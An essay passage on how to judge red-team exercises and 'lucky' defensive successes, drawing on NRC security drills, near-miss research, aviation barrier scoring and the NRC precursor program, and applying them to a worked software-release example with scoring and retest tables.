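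Excuses can also affect which attacks the organizers try. The NRC's staff plan to stop using mock attacks to test certain tactics, including entry through unattended openings, which are narrow pathways across a security boundary. The staff say these tactics are difficult to simulate accurately and don't give both sides a fair chance. The industry agrees and adds that they have led to indeterminate outcomes. They may be right, but a route that is hard to simulate could still be easy for a real attacker to use. The staff intend to look for such weaknesses through other inspections, which will have to be thorough because the exercises will no longer reveal them.

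The attackers may have reasons to go easy on the defenders. The NRC uses two teams of mock attackers at power plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, manages one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military special-operations advisers watch for conflicts of interest. Without that supervision, a verdict of effective might show only that the attackers hadn't tried hard.

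### Who should decide

In the NRC's exercises, the verdict has depended on whether the inspection team leader could reliably determine the outcome. In 2025, the industry asked for a larger role in the exercises. In March, the Nuclear Energy Institute suggested that the NRC choose the features of an attack, the plant write the scenario, and the NRC approve it. In July, the institute asked the NRC to stop leading exercises at operating plants and let the plants lead them. In September, it repeated that request but said it would accept a version of the March plan as a fallback, along with a scoring method to limit the scenarios' complexity.

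The industry got most of what it wanted. The commissioners gave plants a bigger role in writing scenarios, and after the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will switch to observing one exercise that the plant conducts. The staff's February paper had not offered that option.

Groom argues that plants know their own facilities best, so involving them will make scenarios more realistic. Lyman told a reporter that the exercises would become a "dog-and-pony show," according to The Financial Express' *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. The NRC replied that the change reflects the strong security already in place and that it will still provide independent oversight.

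Lyman's worry has some historical support. By 1998, he writes, mock attackers had achieved their goal at 27 of the 57 plants tested, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The industry then pressed the NRC to end the program and later proposed running its own exercises. Results have improved greatly since then, and the NRC recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises a year from 2018 to 2025. But the NRC led those exercises, so they are weaker evidence of how plants will perform when they test themselves.

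Groom's argument supports letting plants help with planning, but not letting them control everything else. The NRC identifies three main protections against conflicts of interest in the exercises it leads: independent attackers, standardized laser equipment, and scenarios it develops itself. It uses none of them when it observes a plant's own exercise. The commissioners have told the staff to prepare to move away from NRC-provided equipment and attackers, with a transition plan due by June 2028. Unless that plan adds new protections, a plant could end up supplying the scenario, the attackers and the controllers for its own test.

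Other organizations can avoid this by letting neither the defenders nor the attackers decide the verdict. Defenders can still help plan an exercise, and attackers can explain what they were about to do. An internal auditor or an outside firm could decide the verdict, provided that its pay doesn't depend on the result. Both teams should submit their objections in writing, and the finding should include any that remain unresolved.

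### Writing the finding

A good finding identifies the attacker, the dates and the versions tested, then gives separate verdicts for the system and the control under test. It lists what stopped the attempts and which of those barriers count toward the system's verdict. If a verdict is indeterminate, the finding should give the reason and the evidence that would settle the question, because a busy manager may otherwise read the verdict as a pass.

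The standard for the control also has to exist before the exercise starts. Suppose the company with the monitor decided in advance to call it effective only if the whole 95 percent range for its stop rate was above 80 percent, and ineffective only if the whole range was below. After 100 attempts with no breach, the finding might read:

From March 2 to March 13, a four-person red team used borrowed developer accounts to make 100 attempts to release a harmful software change, and all of them failed. The release process was **effective** against this red team because three of its normal barriers stopped 42 attempts: the build system rejected 30, the monitor blocked 11, and the reviewing engineer refused 1. The other 58 don't count toward that verdict, because 50 failed through faults in the red team's code and 8 were unfinished at the deadline. The monitor's own performance was **indeterminate**.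 Twelve attempts reached it, all with changes that worked on a copy of the system with the monitor and the engineer's review switched off. The monitor blocked 11 of the 12, citing the harmful code each time. That is a stop rate of 92 percent, but the 95 percent range runs from 65 to 99 percent, and the company's standard is 80 percent. About 40 more independent attempts reaching the monitor, with a similar stop rate, would be enough to raise the bottom of that range above 80 percent. The red team objects to one of the 11 blocks, which it attributes to an unusual file name, but the block still counts because the monitor blocked the change again after the auditor renamed the file and resubmitted it. These findings apply to the versions of the build system and monitor in use on those dates, and do not predict how either would perform against a more skilled attacker.

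## Treating an accidental defensive success as a near miss

In that finding, 50 attempts failed because of faults in the red team's own code, so they counted toward neither verdict. The company still has to act on them, because a criminal with better software could take the same route. Managers can learn from an indeterminate verdict that a question is open, but the verdict doesn't require anyone to answer it.

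A near miss is an event that could have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by chance. An attack tool crashing during an exercise isn't quite a near miss, because the red team was never going to hurt anyone. But as with a near miss, the company can learn how far an attacker got and what was still in the way. Aviation and nuclear regulators have ways of scoring near misses, and experiments on how people judge them suggest why a formal procedure is worthwhile.

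### Why a lucky outcome looks like a success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The manager got similar ratings after a near miss and a success, and significantly different ratings after a failure. By the same logic, a security manager might get as much praise when the attacker's tool crashes before the monitor is tested as when the monitor stops the attack.

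A second set of studies looked at what people do next. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed both groups data on failures but gave only one a paragraph about near misses. The materials also include a computer exercise in which students entered each day's operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and received payoffs. People who knew about near misses tended to choose the riskier option.

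That could be reasonable, because surviving a danger is some evidence that it is small. Suppose a storm has either a 10 percent or a 40 percent chance of wrecking a vehicle, and both seem equally likely, so the average is 25 percent. If the vehicle survives one storm, the estimate should fall only to 22 percent. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation, but their analysis suggests instead that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

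With a crashed attack tool, even that small adjustment is unjustified, because the tool would have crashed whether or not the monitor worked.

### "It didn't happen" and "it almost happened"

How people interpret a near miss affects whether they take precautions afterward. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied people with varying expertise in such hazards, using three settings: evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, such as skipping precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions.

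If a chance arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide, the owner can conclude that the house is safe where it is, or that only the trees saved it. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls the first reading a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable near miss. People who take the resilient view are less likely to prepare for the next hazard than people who don't. An earlier paper, *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), found that people seem to mistake good fortune for resilience.

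Dillon reports that people given vulnerable near-miss information take more precautions than people given resilient information. That doesn't show that they become more careful than people who never heard of the near miss, so the vulnerable account may mainly remove false comfort. Dillon believes both kinds of information affect behavior by changing people's sense of danger, not their estimate of how likely the event is. If so, a correct probability in a report may have little effect unless the report also describes the harm that could have followed.

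Much of this research uses vignettes, short invented scenarios in which participants say what they would do. Participants don't lose a deposit when they turn down a hypothetical cruise, and the scenarios don't include the pressure of a release deadline. Including NASA staff helps, but rating an imaginary manager is still easier than criticizing a colleague. The same few researchers ran most of the studies described here, so independent replications would be valuable.

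Evidence from real events is more mixed. The Social Policy Institute at Washington University in St. Louis examined the finances of people whom a tornado had barely missed. Those with more room on their bank cards reacted more strongly, and the researchers suggest that they were more worried about the next tornado. But the researchers inferred this worry from financial behavior, and these people may have reacted more because they could afford to. Still, some people do become more cautious after a real near miss. A crashed program is probably easier to dismiss than a tornado, because it leaves an error message rather than wrecked houses down the street.

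Leadership also seems to affect whether organizations learn from near misses. Research by Madsen, reported in Design World, found that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle Columbia, which foam debris fatally damaged, launched when near-miss reporting was low. Tinsley also blames poor leadership, along with more basic psychology, for some failures to learn. Nobody has settled what happens when some members of a group see a resilient near miss and others see a vulnerable one. A company can avoid depending on the answer by scoring the event before the meeting.

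### Scoring an event by what was left

The UK Airprox Board, which assesses reports of aircraft coming dangerously close to each other, sometimes records luck as the reason there was no collision. The Aviationist's *Glider Squawk Code Recommended After KC-135 Stratotanker Near Miss* (2025) reports that the Board agreed "providence" was largely why a US Air Force tanker and a glider didn't collide in 2025. DIGIT quotes the same word from another case, in which a pilot met an unidentified object. An exercise log should have an equivalent entry, so that nobody has to credit a barrier just because there is no other option to record.

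The Board also checks which barriers contributed. It counts nine barriers to a mid-air collision outside controlled airspace and weights each by its share of the overall defense. The UK Airprox Board's *Director UKAB's Monthly Update* (2026) applies the method to two light aircraft that passed each other near Newbury, 200 feet apart vertically and less than a tenth of a mile apart horizontally. Neither pilot had arranged an air traffic service, which removed the ground-based barriers that make up a quarter of the total weight. Neither aircraft carried extra equipment to warn of the other, and neither pilot knew the other was near.

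Only three of the nine barriers played any part. The Board rated compliance with the rules as fully effective, and the pilots' planning and lookout as partially effective. It discussed whether lookout had failed completely, but settled on partially effective because one pilot had pushed the nose down at the last moment. Two pilots can obey every rule and still almost collide, so one fully effective barrier doesn't mean that the defense as a whole worked well.

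Airlines can turn this kind of judgment into a score with Event Risk Classification, part of a method called ARMS. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, explains that the scorer answers two questions:

- If the event had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome?
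- How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

The answers correspond to a box in a four-by-four grid, where values range from 1 for a harmless event to 2,500 for the worst. The values rise steeply so that one very dangerous event outweighs many trivial ones. Colored bands show how urgent the follow-up is, and an airline can add up the scores to see whether risk is rising. The Newbury encounter would score near the top, even though both aircraft landed safely, because the likely accident was a collision and almost nothing remained to prevent it.

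ICAO considers the method simple and useful but lists several weaknesses. Experts still have to judge how effective the remaining barriers were, the method treats an accident as a straight chain of events, and nobody has reviewed it since 2010. Its designers meant it only for aviation, so a security team that borrows the two questions has to set its own scale. The EU has a related scheme, whose implementing rules, on EUR-Lex, date from January 2023. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* bases severity on the most likely type of accident and how many people it could kill.

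#### Putting a probability on it

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program is meant to be more exact. In 1978, a review committee urged the agency to study events that might have led to an accident, and the NRC set up the program after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the program's two calculations.

When something happens that could start an accident, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the chance of core damage given that it happened, called the conditional core damage probability. When equipment was out of order but nothing started an accident, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, although the threshold is higher for some events. The threshold for a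 "significant" precursor is one in a thousand.

In 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cracked nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and an emergency sump that debris might have blocked. The core was undamaged, but the NRC estimated that these problems had raised the probability of core damage by 0.006, or about 1 in 170.

The program also looks for faults that overlap. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down unexpectedly and cools normally, without needing one of its backup cooling systems. Twenty days later that system fails a routine test, and engineers determine that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. The analysts then assess the shutdown and the broken system together. In another example, a diesel generator fails its monthly test, and the analysts find that it had been unable to perform its function since it last passed. A monitor that an attack never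 reached is much like the backup cooling system, because any fault it has stays hidden until someone tests it.

### An exercise with a crashed tool

Suppose the company installs a new version of its monitor on May 4, and no red team tests it. On June 4, a red team uses a borrowed developer account to submit a change that makes the customer login page accept a secret master password. The build system accepts the change, but the red team's tool then crashes while requesting a release, so the change never reaches the monitor.

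The log entry should be complete enough for someone outside the exercise to score the event.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What ended the attempt? | The red team's tool ran out of memory |
| Would that stop a real attacker? | Not for long, since the red team fixed it in an hour |
| Which barriers did the attempt pass? | The login system, with a borrowed account, and the build system |
| Which barriers did it never reach? | The monitor, which nobody has tested, and the reviewing engineer, who caught 12 of 20 harmful changes in a March test |
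| What could a working tool have led to? | An attacker signing in to any customer's account |

The company can now imitate the NRC's first calculation by taking the attacker's progress as given and estimating the chance of a breach if the tool had worked. The engineer misses about 40 percent of harmful changes, a rough figure based on only 20 test changes. If the monitor misses 10 percent, as its vendor says, and the two fail independently, the chance of a breach is 4 percent. If the engineer tends to miss the same changes as the monitor, it could be as high as 10 percent. If the monitor doesn't work at all, it is 40 percent. The entry should give the whole range, and the company should plan for 40 percent until it has evidence about the monitor.

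#### Telling people

The monitor's owner needs to know that the new version is still untested. The engineer's manager needs to know that the engineer may be the only working barrier for now, so that nobody cuts review time. The build system's owner should hear that the system accepted a harmful change, regardless of the later crash. Whoever approves releases has to decide whether to add a second reviewer until the retest. If the exercise is secret, the control team can withhold the details from the defenders, but it should still inform someone who can order the extra review.

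The NRC gives a plant's owner 30 days to comment on a precursor analysis before it becomes final. The company could give the barriers' owners two days to correct mistakes in the entry, without delaying the retest. The entry shouldn't assign blame, as most aviation investigations don't.

The summary "The attempt failed and no accounts were affected" is accurate, but the experiments suggest that it can lead readers to the resilient interpretation. A better one is "A harmful change passed two barriers and was stopped only by a crash in the attacker's software. The next barriers were a monitor nobody has tested and an engineer who misses about two in five harmful changes." This wording is appropriate only when the score supports it. If three well-tested barriers had remained, it would be wrong to tell managers that a breach almost happened.

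#### Retesting

The company could set its deadlines for a retest in advance, using the same two questions as the airlines.

| Most credible outcome | Two or more tested barriers remained | One remained | None remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers get into customers' accounts | Next planned exercise | Within a week | Within a day, with releases paused |
| The service goes down for hours | Next planned exercise | Within a month | Within a week |
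| A brief nuisance | Log only | Log only | Next planned exercise |

The master password belongs in the top row, and the engineer is the only barrier that has been tested, so the company has a week. The red team first runs a positive control on a copy of the system. It then resubmits the change to the live system on June 9, with someone standing by to withdraw it before release.

If the monitor blocks the change and lists the master password as the reason, the company knows that the monitor is connected and can detect this attack, though the attack has reached the monitor only once.

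Suppose instead that the monitor scores the change as dangerous, but the change stays in the queue because nobody connected the new version's blocking function. The monitor has then been unable to block anything for 36 days. The company should fix the connection and run every change it released in that time through the monitor, in case a real attacker submitted one of them.

The company can also estimate how much risk it ran. If it expects one such attack to reach the monitor every two years, it should expect about 0.05 in 36 days. The broken monitor raised each attack's chance of success from 4 percent to 40 percent, so it added about 1.8 percentage points to the chance of a breach. If the engineer was also on vacation for 10 of those days and nobody else reviewed the changes, the figure rises to about 2.6 points. Half of that comes from the 10 days when both faults overlapped, which the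 company would miss if it examined each fault separately.

### Keeping the effort in proportion

Red teams' tools crash so often that treating every crash as an alarm would soon exhaust an organization's staff. Recording and scoring each crash takes a few minutes, so the frequency of crashes is a much weaker argument against doing that.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 event reports from nuclear plants in 2024. A quick check against a list of criteria eliminated 141 of them. Analysts examined the other 24 and found nine precursors, and an inspection revealed a tenth. From 2015 to 2024 the program found 74 precursors, two of which accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk.

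A company's accidental successes may vary in importance, and it can't tell which ones matter without looking briefly at all of them. Grouping similar cases saves time. If 50 attack attempts crashed, and the same bug stopped 40 of them before they reached the login page, those 40 need only one log entry and one repair. An attempt that crashed after passing two barriers should get its own entry.

People may also stop listening after too many warnings. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of Hurricane Bertha, which prompted evacuations in South Carolina in 1996 but struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuations played only a minor part in people's decisions about leaving. Two storms are limited evidence, and people pay more attention to a hurricane than to a weekly email from the security department. It would be wise to keep urgent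 messages for the top row of the table.

The people who screen entries can make mistakes, especially if they want a short list. The NRC's criteria include any event that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage, even if it fits no other category. A company could add a similar rule and have someone outside the team rescore a few randomly chosen low-priority entries every few months.

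The low scores are also worth keeping because they can reveal a pattern. In the three years to 2024, the NRC recorded 16 precursors involving failed emergency diesel generators, tying the highest count for any three-year period in the program's history. The trend over the decade isn't statistically significant, but the agency could notice the increase only because it had counted failures that damaged no reactor. If, in a third of a company's lucky passes, the attack stopped just before reaching the same monitor, the next exercise should start at that monitor.
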